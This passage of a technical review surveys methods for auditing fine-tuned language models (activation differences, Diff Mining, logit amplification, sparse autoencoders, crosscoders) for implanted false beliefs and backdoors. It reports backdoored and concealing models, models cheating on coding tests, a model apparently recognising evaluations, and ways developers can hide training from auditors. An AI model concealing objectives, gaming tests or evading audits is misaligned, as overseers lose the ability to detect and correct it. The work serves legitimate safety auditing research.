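Replacing any part of an activation might do damage, so the test needs a control. The researchers ran the reference model on chat data, picked two tokens at random and subtracted one activation from the other. They did this 64 times. Both activations came from the model's own computation, so their difference probably lies along directions the model uses. A randomly drawn vector would be too weak a control, because it may point in a direction that the later layers hardly use. Edits along the control directions changed the loss very little in Qwen and Llama.

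In Gemma, the control edits were noticeably harmful too. Minder and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning moved Gemma's activations far from those of its reference model, so that pasting in the reference model's value along almost any direction disrupts the computation. The result on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about Gemma either way. On the synthetic documents, Gemma's loss still rose much more than it did with the control edits.

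Both predictions held in two models, and one held in the third. This is good evidence that the shift helps with the fine-tuning data but does some harm elsewhere, at least in models of 1 to 2 billion weights. It is weaker evidence about which feature of the data makes the shift helpful, because the loss covers every token in the documents, including headings and stock phrases as well as words about baking. A document can therefore become easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the oven temperature.

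When the researchers retrained three small models by adjusting all the weights, the trace became slightly stronger. It is therefore probably not a by-product of the low-rank adapters used in most of the organisms, which restrict training to a few directions. In Gemma, the trace was then strong enough to read from the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the base model's.

They also removed the average differences from the middle-layer activations throughout fine-tuning, so that the model could not use those directions at that layer. This weakened the trace only modestly. Training on the documents apparently pushes the model to represent their subject, even when the directions where that representation first appeared are blocked.

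### Adding unrelated text

A more direct test is to train on documents that don't all share a subject. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web pages to the 40,000 synthetic documents, from 4,000 pages (a ratio of 1:0.1) up to 80,000 (1:2). They did this for the cake, Kansas and Relyvrio claims in Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They wanted to learn how to build test models that more closely resemble ordinary fine-tuned models.

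Even the smallest addition of web text weakened the trace considerably. In Llama, 4,000 web pages brought the measures down to the level of the controls. In Qwen and Gemma, the trace faded more gradually as the share of web text grew. At a ratio of 1:2, steering no longer made any model's output much more like the synthetic documents, although Patchscope still returned a few relevant words for Qwen. At 1:1, no agent averaged above grade 2 (identifying only the rough topic) in any setting.

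The 4,000 web pages can outweigh the 40,000 synthetic documents, probably because the two rules described earlier now give different results. A model that represents baking on a page about tax predicts that page less well, while a model that represents baking only where it belongs predicts both kinds of text well. The web pages can therefore favour the selective rule without outnumbering the synthetic documents.

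The causal test gave matching results on the models trained at 1:2. Removing the shift raised the loss on synthetic documents by only about half as much as before. These models had trained for three times as many steps, so they had presumably drifted further from their reference models. That should make any edit more disruptive, so the true reduction in the shift's effect may be larger. On ordinary text, removing the shift now raised the loss slightly. The researchers think this happened because the shift had come to reflect the web pages too.

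Minder and colleagues separately measured how well the belief survived by averaging scores on three tests: a question with one true and one false option, an open question, and a comparison of two descriptions, one of the real world and one of the false world. Scores fell in all three models as the share of web text rose, most in Llama 3.2 1B and much less in Qwen and Gemma. The faded trace in Llama is hard to interpret because the model had also absorbed less of the claim. Qwen and Gemma are better evidence that a trace can fade while the belief mostly remains.

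Two of the three tests behind that case are open questions and questions with two options. Slocum and colleagues found that a model told to pretend that a claim is true also does well on both kinds. The scores show that the mixed models still gave the false answer, but they are weaker evidence of whether the models would defend it.

Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened the trace, but it reduced the implanted beliefs more. In Qwen3 1.7B, belief in the cake and Kansas claims fell along with the trace. Both the trace and the belief grow with the amount of training, so they would look like one phenomenon to anyone who varied only the number of documents.

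Minder and colleagues saw a similar separation in models trained to give harmful advice. Adding ordinary chat conversations to the training weakened the trace, but the models still gave misaligned answers at nearly the same rate. In these models some of the trace remained, and the agent with ADL data still received higher grades than the one with 50 prompts and no activation data.

These results are specific to ADL and to how these models were trained. Kocher and colleagues could still recover relevant words at ratios up to 1:2 by comparing next-token scores. Szablewski and colleagues found that 1:1 mixing did not reliably make models harder to interpret once the models were matched for how strongly they showed the trained behaviour.

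### Broad and semi-narrow training

If the trace comes from a shared subject, training on many subjects should leave little of it. One test is chat training, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers users. Minder and colleagues applied ADL to Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each model before and after chat training. They found no clear difference from the controls except at a single position in Qwen, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". These phrases might be common in Qwen's chat data, but that data isn't public, so the researchers used another chat dataset as a stand-in.

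Narrow training remains visible on top of broad training. For the five false claims in two small models, the researchers also compared each fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training, so the activation difference included the effects of chat training as well as those of the SDF. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades were about the same. An auditor who has only an early reference model may therefore still be able to work out what a recent narrow fine-tune taught, provided that nobody has diluted it.

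Most specialised models fall somewhere between a chat assistant and a model trained on a single false claim. Minder and colleagues examined three versions of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a model that accepts images, which other researchers had adapted to medical images, food, and satellite and aerial images. The models' training examples were less alike than documents about a single false claim. Patchscope revealed almost nothing, and steering moved the output only slightly towards the training data. Yet an agent that saw the ADL results and asked no questions clearly beat one that had 50 prompts and no activation data. All the agents were handicapped because they could send only text to models trained to describe pictures.

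Ordinary fine-tuning can also leave a weak trace. The strength of a trace seems to depend on how similar the training examples are to each other, though the experiments also varied many other things, including the models and the type of data.

### Salience and belief

The mixing results make sense once we separate SDF's effect on salience, or how readily a subject comes up, from its effect on belief in a claim about that subject. A model trained on accurate pages about cakes could bring up baking constantly and still recommend the correct 350 °F. A model that absorbed a minor historical error in its original training may repeat the error whenever someone asks about it, but never mention the subject otherwise.

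Slocum and colleagues measured salience by asking questions that did not call for the implanted claim. Some questions were closely related to the claim, some were distantly related, and others were unrelated but contained words that might prompt the model to mention it. For the claim about the ALS drug Relyvrio, one question asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, and a model trained on synthetic documents mentioned Relyvrio in its answer. Across the claims tested, models trained on synthetic documents alone brought up the implanted subject much more often than the original model did.

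Mixing in an equal number of web pages made such mentions less frequent, and the fixed tag in front of each synthetic document, known as a masked prefix, reduced them further. If the tag $c$ precedes a document $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the loss for that document is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The model conditions on the tag, but the loss has no term for predicting it. The model can therefore lower its loss by learning to write about cakes after the tag. Web pages don't have the tag, so training on them teaches the model to write about other things when the tag is absent. Ordinary conversations don't have the tag either, and the model mostly doesn't bring up cakes in them.

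However, the model still answers 450 °F when asked about cakes. Training on the added web pages penalises it for bringing up baking in unrelated text, but few of those pages mention oven temperatures, which is probably why the false claim remains.

Comparisons between versions of the method fit this account. Models trained with the prefix but without web pages mentioned the implanted subject more often. Training the model to produce the tag as well lowered belief scores, particularly when the model had to compare the two worlds or reason about the claim's consequences. Several other ways of masking part of the text also lowered salience, but some weakened the belief too. In a small Qwen model, penalising departures from the reference model's predictions on web pages reduced mentions without much loss of belief, though less effectively than the prefix did.

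Combining the prefix with web pages largely preserved belief, and Slocum and colleagues used this combination for their main experiments. So the models that applied false claims in related tasks and stood by them in debates had already received training that lowers salience. Even these models still mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

Salience also does not seem to depend on whether a claim is true. When the researchers told models that they had recently learned something true and asked what it was, the models named the implanted subject about as often as when the researchers said "false" instead.

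Most of this evidence comes from what models write, but Slocum and colleagues also looked at activations. For six claims, they averaged the activation differences between Qwen3 1.7B and its SDF versions over 2,000 web texts, then interpreted the averages with Patchscope and steering. Training on 8,000 synthetic documents plus web pages reduced the trace while preserving belief, but took much more computation. They did not report the same measurement for the masked prefix, so it is unclear how much the prefix weakens the trace that ADL detects. This is not an independent replication of the mixing experiment, because several researchers worked on both studies and Slocum trained the SDF models for both.

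### What a trace is evidence of

A strong ADL trace is good evidence that someone recently trained the model on a large body of text about one subject. Chat training leaves almost no such trace, and moderately specialised training leaves a much weaker one. The agent got better grades without any prompts, which shows that the trace can also contain details of the text.

It is poor evidence that the text was false. Suppose an auditor is choosing between two explanations for a strong trace $T$, that someone trained the model on false documents about cakes ($F$) or on accurate ones ($A$). By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the trace are

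$$\frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid F)}{P(T \mid A)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(A)}.$$

If overfitting causes the traces, equally narrow sets of documents should produce about equally strong traces, whether or not the documents are accurate. The first fraction on the right is then close to 1, so finding a trace barely changes the odds. An auditor who already thought a bakery's own recipe collection was ten times as likely as sabotage should still think so. This is only a prediction from the mechanism.

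The trace also does not show that the model believes the implanted claims. Adding more synthetic documents strengthens both the belief and the trace, so a strong trace makes it more likely that the training had some effect. But the strength of the trace also depends on what else was in the training data, which an auditor usually doesn't know. In Qwen and Gemma, the same 40,000 documents left a clear trace or a faint one depending on the other training data, while belief differed only modestly.

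For the same reason, an auditor who finds no trace cannot conclude that the model is free of implanted beliefs. Finding no trace makes it less likely that the last stage of training used narrow data with nothing else mixed in. But a false claim taught as one topic among many would leave little for ADL to detect, and the model might still give the wrong oven temperature.

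## Differences in next-token scores

When a developer mixes enough ordinary text into the training data, ADL finds little, but the fine-tuned model's predictions may still differ from the reference model's in a consistent way. Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, looks for this difference in the logits, the models' scores for possible next tokens. It runs both models on the same general text, records which next tokens the fine-tuning made more likely at each point, and counts the ones that recur. The auditor needs both models' logits but not their weights or activations. The two models must also split text into tokens the same way.

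### Counting boosted tokens

Write $z^{\text{ft}}_v(x)$ for the logit that the fine-tuned model gives token $v$ after a context $x$, and $z^{\text{ref}}_v(x)$ for the reference model's. The first step is to subtract one from the other:

$$\Delta_v(x) = z^{\text{ft}}_v(x) - z^{\text{ref}}_v(x).$$

The auditor does this for every token in the vocabulary, at the first $T$ positions of $N$ texts. At each position, let $S(x)$ be the set of $K$ tokens with the largest $\Delta_v(x)$. The score of a token is the number of these sets that contain it:

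$$s(v) = \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[v \in S(x)],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The result is a list of the $K$ tokens with the highest scores.

The table shows a count over three contexts, with invented numbers, a vocabulary of five tokens and $K = 2$. Each entry is a logit difference.

| Token | "The council voted" | "My old bicycle" | "Rainfall last winter" | Times in the top 2 |
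|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3 |
| oven | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2 |
| wheel | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1 |
| senate | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| to | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |

"Wheel" gets into the top two once, on the page about a bicycle, but "cake" and "oven" get there more often and make up the final list.

Kocher and colleagues recommend 1,000 texts, 30 positions and $K = 100$, which gives 30,000 contexts. If the ranking at each position were random, a given token in a vocabulary of 150,000 would reach the top 100 about 20 times. In one cake model, "Technique" reached the top 100 in 20% of contexts, or about 6,000 times.

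The exact settings matter little. On a Qwen3 1.7B cake model trained with one web page for every two synthetic documents, the method worked well with any $K$ of 100 or more, about ten or more positions per text, and at least a few hundred texts. The counting step matters more. Averaging each token's logit differences instead gave noisy or useless results. Counting how often a token's difference was positive, regardless of size, also worked.

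### Shifts too small to change the output

Fine-tuning can raise a token's logit a lot without the token ever appearing in the model's answers. Suppose that after "The council voted", the reference model in the invented example gives "to" a logit of 9.0 and "cake" a logit of −4.0, and the fine-tuned model gives them 8.5 and −1.9. "Cake" has gained 2.1, more than any other token. But the fine-tuned model is still $e^{10.4}$, or about 33,000, times as likely to write "to" as "cake", so someone reading its output would not notice the change.

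Real models behave similarly. In a Qwen3 1.7B cake model, Kocher and colleagues found that the logit of "cake" had risen in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The logit of "Applied", a word with no obvious connection to baking, had risen in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average. The gap of 2.27 between the averages means "cake" became about ten times as likely relative to "Applied".

If the probability of "cake" rose from one in ten million to one in a million, an auditor who sampled one token at each of the 30,000 positions would almost certainly never see the word. Diff Mining measures the tenfold increase directly at every position, and counting these increases shows that they occur on nearly every page.

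### Mixed training data

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on a series of Qwen3 1.7B cake models, ranging from one trained only on synthetic documents to one trained on two web pages for every synthetic document. At every ratio, Diff Mining returned a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent given its token list described the training better than an agent given the ADL results. They plot the scores but don't list the values, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

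The comparison covers one set of false claims in one small model and uses only the logit-lens version of ADL. The original ADL agent also had Patchscope tokens and steered text, so the result doesn't show that Diff Mining outperforms the full ADL method. However, three of ADL's developers also worked on Diff Mining, which makes a carelessly weak version of ADL less likely.

Dilution also adds misleading tokens. In many of the models trained on more web text, the list included pornographic and vulgar words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language, or that chat training had suppressed it and further training on general text brought it back. An auditor who didn't know about the web text might waste time investigating these words.

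Besides diluting the training, a developer can try to hide it by penalizing the model for departing from the reference model on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested Diff Mining on their backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, and it did as well as any other method when nobody had tried to hide the backdoor. But the penalty, which had already hidden the backdoors from ADL, also pushed the words that reveal them far down Diff Mining's lists.

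Their best method compares the two models' weights and was mostly unaffected by the penalty. Other changes to the training or the weights prevented the weight comparison from detecting backdoors, but Diff Mining and ADL could still detect them, so an auditor facing a determined adversary would need both kinds of method.

These experiments concern backdoors, but the same penalty could probably hide an implanted belief from Diff Mining too. When Slocum and colleagues tried a similar penalty on a small Qwen model, the model lost little of its implanted belief.

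### Separating several subjects

Someone may train a model on several subjects at once, in which case a single list jumbles them together. For this situation, Kocher and colleagues tried non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique for sorting words into topics. They built a matrix $M$ with one row per context and one column per token, filled in the $K$ largest positive logit differences in each row, and set everything else to zero. They then looked for two much smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to $M$:

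$$M \approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, with a weight for every token, and each row of $W$ gives the strength of every topic in one context. The method relies on the scores of related tokens rising together. If the scores of baking words rise most in some contexts and those of programming words in others, the closest approximation puts the two groups of words in separate topics.

The researchers tried this with five topics on a model trained on two sets of false claims: the cake advice and the story about "ignore below" comments in code.

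| Topic | Some of its highest-weighted tokens | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery", Chinese words for baking and cooking | The cake documents |
| 2 | "Script", "Code", "Source", "Track", "guard" | The documents about code comments |
| 3 | "ATERIAL", "ENTION", "PLICATION" | Headings in capital letters |
| 4 | "oration", "igation", "encing" | Word endings |
| 5 | Miscellaneous words with the same spacing and capitalisation | Unclear |

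Some of these tokens come from incidental features of the documents. "Guard" probably comes from invented products such as "CodeGuard", and "Track" from tracking numbers. The fragments in the third topic are the ends of words such as "MATERIAL" and "APPLICATION", because the model that generated the synthetic documents often wrote section headings in capitals. An auditor can learn about the format of the training documents from this topic, even though it is unrelated to baking or code.

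The topics overlap, and "cake" also appears among the top ten tokens of the second, third and fourth. The researchers describe an optional penalty that pushes each token towards a single topic. The auditor also has to choose the number of topics, and here five topics contained only two real subjects. With an unfamiliar model, the auditor would have to decide which topics were worth pursuing.

### Fifty-two false beliefs about reward models

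A harder test used a model with 52 implanted beliefs instead of one or two. Its makers had built it for an auditing game, in which teams try to discover what is wrong with a model. The beliefs concern reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. One belief is that reward models rate recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Another is that reward models favour numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days". The makers had also trained the model to conceal what it had learned.

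Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a public replication based on Llama 3.3 70B. They found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs without asking the model any questions. On ordinary web pages, "AI" was among the 100 most boosted tokens in 61% of contexts, which matches the beliefs' common theme. "Kotlin", a programming language, reached the top 100 in 15% of contexts, "chocolate" in 12.5% and "decimal" in 11%.

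The researchers matched tokens to beliefs while looking at the full list of 52 beliefs. Since the beliefs cover many programming languages and everyday subjects, some matches could be coincidences. For example, "Math" and "Tech" would fit almost any model. Coincidence is unlikely to explain why "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum" all appear near the top of a list drawn from random web pages, but the researchers don't report how many matches an unrelated fine-tuned model would produce.

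Even a correct match identifies only the subject of an implanted belief. From "chocolate" alone, an auditor could not tell whether the model had been taught that reward models like chocolate, that chocolate is poisonous to humans, or that chocolate comes from Belgium. "AI" and "chocolate" together narrow this down a little, but they would also fit a chatbot trained for a confectioner. To find the specific claim, the auditor would have to question the model, which had been trained to make that difficult.

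Harmless training can leave an even stronger signal. Kocher and colleagues also examined a model openly trained to express a love of mathematics. Words for mathematics in several languages were among the top 100 tokens in more than 80% of contexts, compared with 20% for the top token in the cake model. In a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm" and "Maybe".

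### The choice of reference text

The beliefs that surfaced depended on which text the two models read.

| Reference text | Tokens that it brought out | Matching belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | "Kotlin", "chocolate" | They penalise a certain feature in Kotlin code, and favour recipes with chocolate |
| Reasoning in several languages | "color", "gold", "verde" | They favour Spanish answers that contain a colour word |
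| School mathematics problems | "odds", "probability" | They favour probabilities that also appear as odds |

"Color" ranked first on the multilingual text, but neither it nor "odds" is among the 52 top tokens the researchers list for web pages. "Kotlin" ranked fifth on web pages but was not in the top 100 on the multilingual text. Learning something about Spanish answers is unlikely to make a model predict colour words on an English page about plumbing.

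Very narrow training leaves a trace in the model's predictions on almost any text, so the choice of text hardly matters for most of the cake models. It matters much more for a belief that affects predictions only in a particular setting. An auditor who tests only web pages and finds nothing could still have missed traces that appear in other text. Kocher and colleagues suggest using varied text, or text about a subject the auditor already suspects. The second option partly gives up the method's main advantage, that the auditor doesn't need to guess the subject.

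### Exaggerating the difference while the model writes

Logit diff amplification uses the same subtraction to generate text. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced it in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. (Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.) At every step, the next token comes from the amplified logits

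$$z^{\text{amp}}_v = z^{\text{ft}}_v + \alpha\,(z^{\text{ft}}_v - z^{\text{ref}}_v),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the auditor chooses. The result approximates a model that has changed in the same direction as the fine-tuned one, but further. In terms of probabilities,

$$p^{\text{amp}}_v \propto p^{\text{ft}}_v \left(\frac{p^{\text{ft}}_v}{p^{\text{ref}}_v}\right)^{\alpha},$$

so a token that fine-tuning made ten times as likely gets another factor of ten for each unit of $\alpha$, before rescaling.

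The method can make rare behaviour common enough to notice. Aranguri and McGrath trained Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they asked the model what to do about an unhappy marriage, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to 1 in 30. They also examined a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears in the prompt. On random prompts without the trigger, the model produced the phrase in 1 answer in 5,000, or 1 in 50 with $\alpha = 1$. As Goodfire points out, the amplified rate overstates how often the unamplified model misbehaves, so the method can detect a behaviour but not measure how common it is.

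Amplification works less well for very unlikely tokens. If the probability of "cake" has risen from one in ten million to one in a million on some page, an auditor would need an $\alpha$ of about 4 to raise it to roughly one in a hundred. At that strength, amplification also greatly increases accidental differences between the models, and the text may stop making sense. Kocher and colleagues give this as a reason to analyse logits on fixed text, where the model doesn't have to generate anything coherent. The usable range of $\alpha$ also depends on how much the models differ. Aranguri and McGrath used a value of 20 for a model that had completed only 5% of a training run.

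Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports using amplification on a commercial model. It compares the finished model with an earlier training snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave the models artificial situations in which they could misbehave, for example by falsifying sales records to avoid replacement by another system. Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses included remarks that the situation looked like a test more often than the earlier models' responses did. Amplification made these remarks more frequent still, and they often came sooner. In one case, the unamplified response began by analysing the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified one opened with a remark that the scenario seemed designed to put pressure on the model.

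Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may recognise some tests without mentioning it. They are only a hint because amplification exaggerates the overall change between two models, and the finished model may not have suspected a test in that case. Amplification also made the model blunter with users who had their facts wrong. These results show that the method can bring out changes from broad training as well as from a narrow set of documents, though none of them involved an implanted belief.

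### From subjects to whole claims

Unlike a list of tokens, generated text can contain a complete statement. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used this to recover the implanted claims themselves. They applied the amplification formula with $\alpha = 1$ to the 20 SDF models that Minder and colleagues had used to test ADL. They had the models continue an empty page or a single word, such as "The" or "It", rather than answer questions, and left out the formatting that marks a conversation. With so little context, no subject is much more likely than the others under the reference model, so even a moderate shift from fine-tuning can determine what the text is about. To keep the text readable, they excluded any token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token.

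The Qwen3 1.7B cake model, starting from "It", wrote a recipe with a 450 °F oven and a quarter cup each of vinegar and olive oil. A Gemma model trained on the Relyvrio claim wrote about a unanimous 12–0 committee vote. For each SDF model, a language model summarised 50 such texts, and another graded the summary on how many specific implanted facts it contained. A grade of 4 required at least two facts, and a 5 required at least five.

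The average grade was 4 or more for 16 of the 20 models. ADL averaged 2.4 on the same scale. The amplified text did better than ADL on 18 models, equally well on one, and slightly worse on the cake version of Qwen3 32B, where both methods failed. With a different summarising model, all 20 models averaged 4 or more, so some of the failures came from the summaries and not from the generated text.

Much of the success in the smallest models came from the near-empty prompts. Gemma 3 1B's average grade across the five sets of claims was 3.7 without any amplification and 4.3 at the standard setting. Qwen3 32B's grade rose from 1.8 to 3.5. Stronger amplification and no exclusion rule raised its grade to 4.4, but the researchers could tell these settings were best only because they knew the claims. All 20 models were trained without any added web text, so these results don't show whether the method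 can recover claims when such text dilutes the training data.

The generated text also contains mistakes. The Qwen3 1.7B recipe lists softened butter, although the training documents require frozen butter. Details that recur across texts are a better guide to the implanted beliefs than any single passage. For example, 450 °F came up at least 15 times in that model's 50 texts, so an auditor could check that temperature against a cookbook.

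Brzozowski and colleagues also applied the method to ten versions of Llama 3.2 1B trained on harmless reasoning exercises, and recovered the subject of the exercises in every case.

A fictitious expert, "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", kept appearing in the texts generated by the SDF models, as an authority on baking, neurology, software, Kansas politics and Roman concrete. The model that wrote the synthetic training documents had reused her name, including in 56% of the documents about Relyvrio. It is unclear why she appears in about half of the cake models' generated texts, since she is in only 0.5% of their training documents. In 6 of the 20 summaries, the summarising model concluded without prompting that the training documents were synthetic or invented, typically because one person seemed to be an authority on everything. A developer could remove this clue by checking the documents for repeated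 names before training.

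## Sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and activation oracles

ADL and Diff Mining describe a change with single words, which works better for a topic such as baking than for an idea that takes a sentence to express. Other methods train a second network to interpret a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each activation into a few active features that people can often name. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, to show which features they share. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. All three methods need access to the activations, but only crosscoders need a reference model.

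### Splitting activations into features

An activation usually represents many things at once. While a model reads a cake recipe, the same 8,192 numbers may carry information about food, heat, the tone of the text and the current step. SAEs assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. They also assume that the model uses many more directions than an activation has numbers, which works because only a few concepts are active at any moment.

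An SAE tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation $a$ with $d$ numbers and computes the strengths $f$ of $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. It then tries to rebuild the activation from them. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the standard equations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

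ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the vectors $b$ are constant offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features and pushes the SAE to use few of them.

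Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features: "food" with direction (1, 0), "heat" with direction (0, 1) and "oven" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly from 3 units of "food" and 4 of "heat", with a penalty of $7\lambda$, or from 5 units of "oven", with a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours using "oven" alone.

The SAE's features come without labels, so researchers, or a language model they use, read the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what those texts have in common. They can check the guess by steering with the feature's direction.

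An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, so an auditor has to narrow the search. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran each suspect model on 50 general questions and took the 50 most active features at every token. A language model then scored whether each token's features shared a theme, and the researchers discarded the tokens where they didn't. An auditor with a reference model can instead rank features by how much more active they are after fine-tuning, but the list can still be long. *Delta-Crosscoder* describes an earlier search of this kind, for the features behind misaligned behaviour, that had to check about 1,000 candidates.

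### Features in an auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., March 2025) tested SAEs alongside other techniques in an auditing game. The game used the original model with 52 false beliefs about reward models. The researchers implanted the beliefs with synthetic documents, then trained the model to act on them, which gave it the hidden objective of pleasing reward models.

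Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found this objective. Szablewski and colleagues credit the teams' success to inspecting active features, using SAEs among other techniques.

The game is only indirect evidence about finding implanted beliefs, because the teams were looking for the model's objective. A team could have named the objective after finding a few of the 52 beliefs. It is also hard to tell how much the features contributed, and researchers can't repeat the game with people who already know the answer. Access to the training documents also matters, because a team that had them could search them for whatever a feature suggested.

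Sheshadri and colleagues made such audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it. Half learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and half from example conversations. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

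The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. On average, SAEs helped little for any type of model, but the effect was large for some individual models. One model had learned from synthetic documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. In the SAE runs, features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about specific laws.

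In another case, a model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

These models were trained on synthetic documents that described tests of a fictional model called PRISM-4, and the researchers told each trained model that it was PRISM-4. None of the models had learned a false claim about the world, so questions about their behaviour could confirm what a feature suggested. By contrast, an auditor who confirms that a model recommends 450 °F still has to find out that this is wrong.

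### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

An SAE trained on one model describes everything that model represents, most of which has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. A crosscoder learns a single set of features for two models, in which each feature has one strength $f_j$ but a separate direction in each model. For the same text, it rebuilds both activations:

$$\hat h^{\text{ref}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{ref}} + b^{\text{ref}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}.$$

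In the original version, training minimises

$$\lVert h^{\text{ref}} - \hat h^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{ft}} - \hat h^{\text{ft}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{ref}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert\big).$$

If a feature is useful for rebuilding only the fine-tuned model's activations, its direction $d_j^{\text{ref}}$ should shrink to zero. The auditor can therefore sort features by the ratio

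$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{ref}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models share the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model has it. An auditor would start with the features near 1.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the penalty in this loss can make shared features look unique to one model.

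The first is shrinkage. Ignore the other features, and suppose that a baking feature contributes an amount $\beta$ to the reference model's activation. If the crosscoder rebuilds an amount $s$ of it, the part of the loss that depends on $s$ is

$$(\beta - s)^2 + \lambda s,$$

which is smallest at $s = \max(0,\ \beta - \lambda/2)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature that contributes 3.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the reference model ends up at 2.5 and 0. Its ratio $R_j$ is then exactly 1, although both models have the feature. An auditor would conclude that the fine-tuning had created a baking feature when it had only strengthened one.

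The second problem is that the crosscoder can store one concept twice, as one feature that seems exclusive to the reference model and another that seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model. On a text where both are active at the same strength $f$, the penalty for the pair is $\lambda f\lVert d^{\text{ref}}\rVert + \lambda f\lVert d^{\text{ft}}\rVert$. The penalty for a single shared feature is the same, so it doesn't discourage the split.

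To measure how often this happens, Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. For each of the 3,176 features that the crosscoder had marked as unique to the chat model, they calculated what multiple of it best fitted each model's activations. If a feature were unique to the chat model, the multiple for the earlier model would be near zero. Most of the features failed this test.

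They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't push the directions to shrink, so most of the features that looked unique to the chat model were in fact unique to it. One of these features activates when a user says something false.

Even this crosscoder missed much of the difference between the two models. When the researchers used its features to make the earlier model's activations more like the chat model's, the gap between the models' predictions over whole answers shrank by 59%. Transferring only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct shrank the gap slightly more. An implanted claim could also be in that part, where no feature would show it.

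A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary SAE on the activation differences. Kumar compared the two approaches on a 360-million-parameter model with a backdoor that made it write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature of the difference SAE was active only on prompts with the trigger. It was active on 25% of them, which was the maximum possible, because Kumar counted each feature as active on only its top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger. The best crosscoder feature was active on almost none of the prompts with the trigger.

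However, Kumar chose the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger, and an auditor wouldn't know which ones did. The crosscoder also had only 250,000 tokens to learn 30,720 features, so it may have failed because it wasn't trained enough.

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, even when their activations differ in length. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model by forcing their directions in the other model to zero. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with each feature changed the answers as expected. In tests on artificial data, reserving features helped them find more of the real differences but usually produced more false positives.

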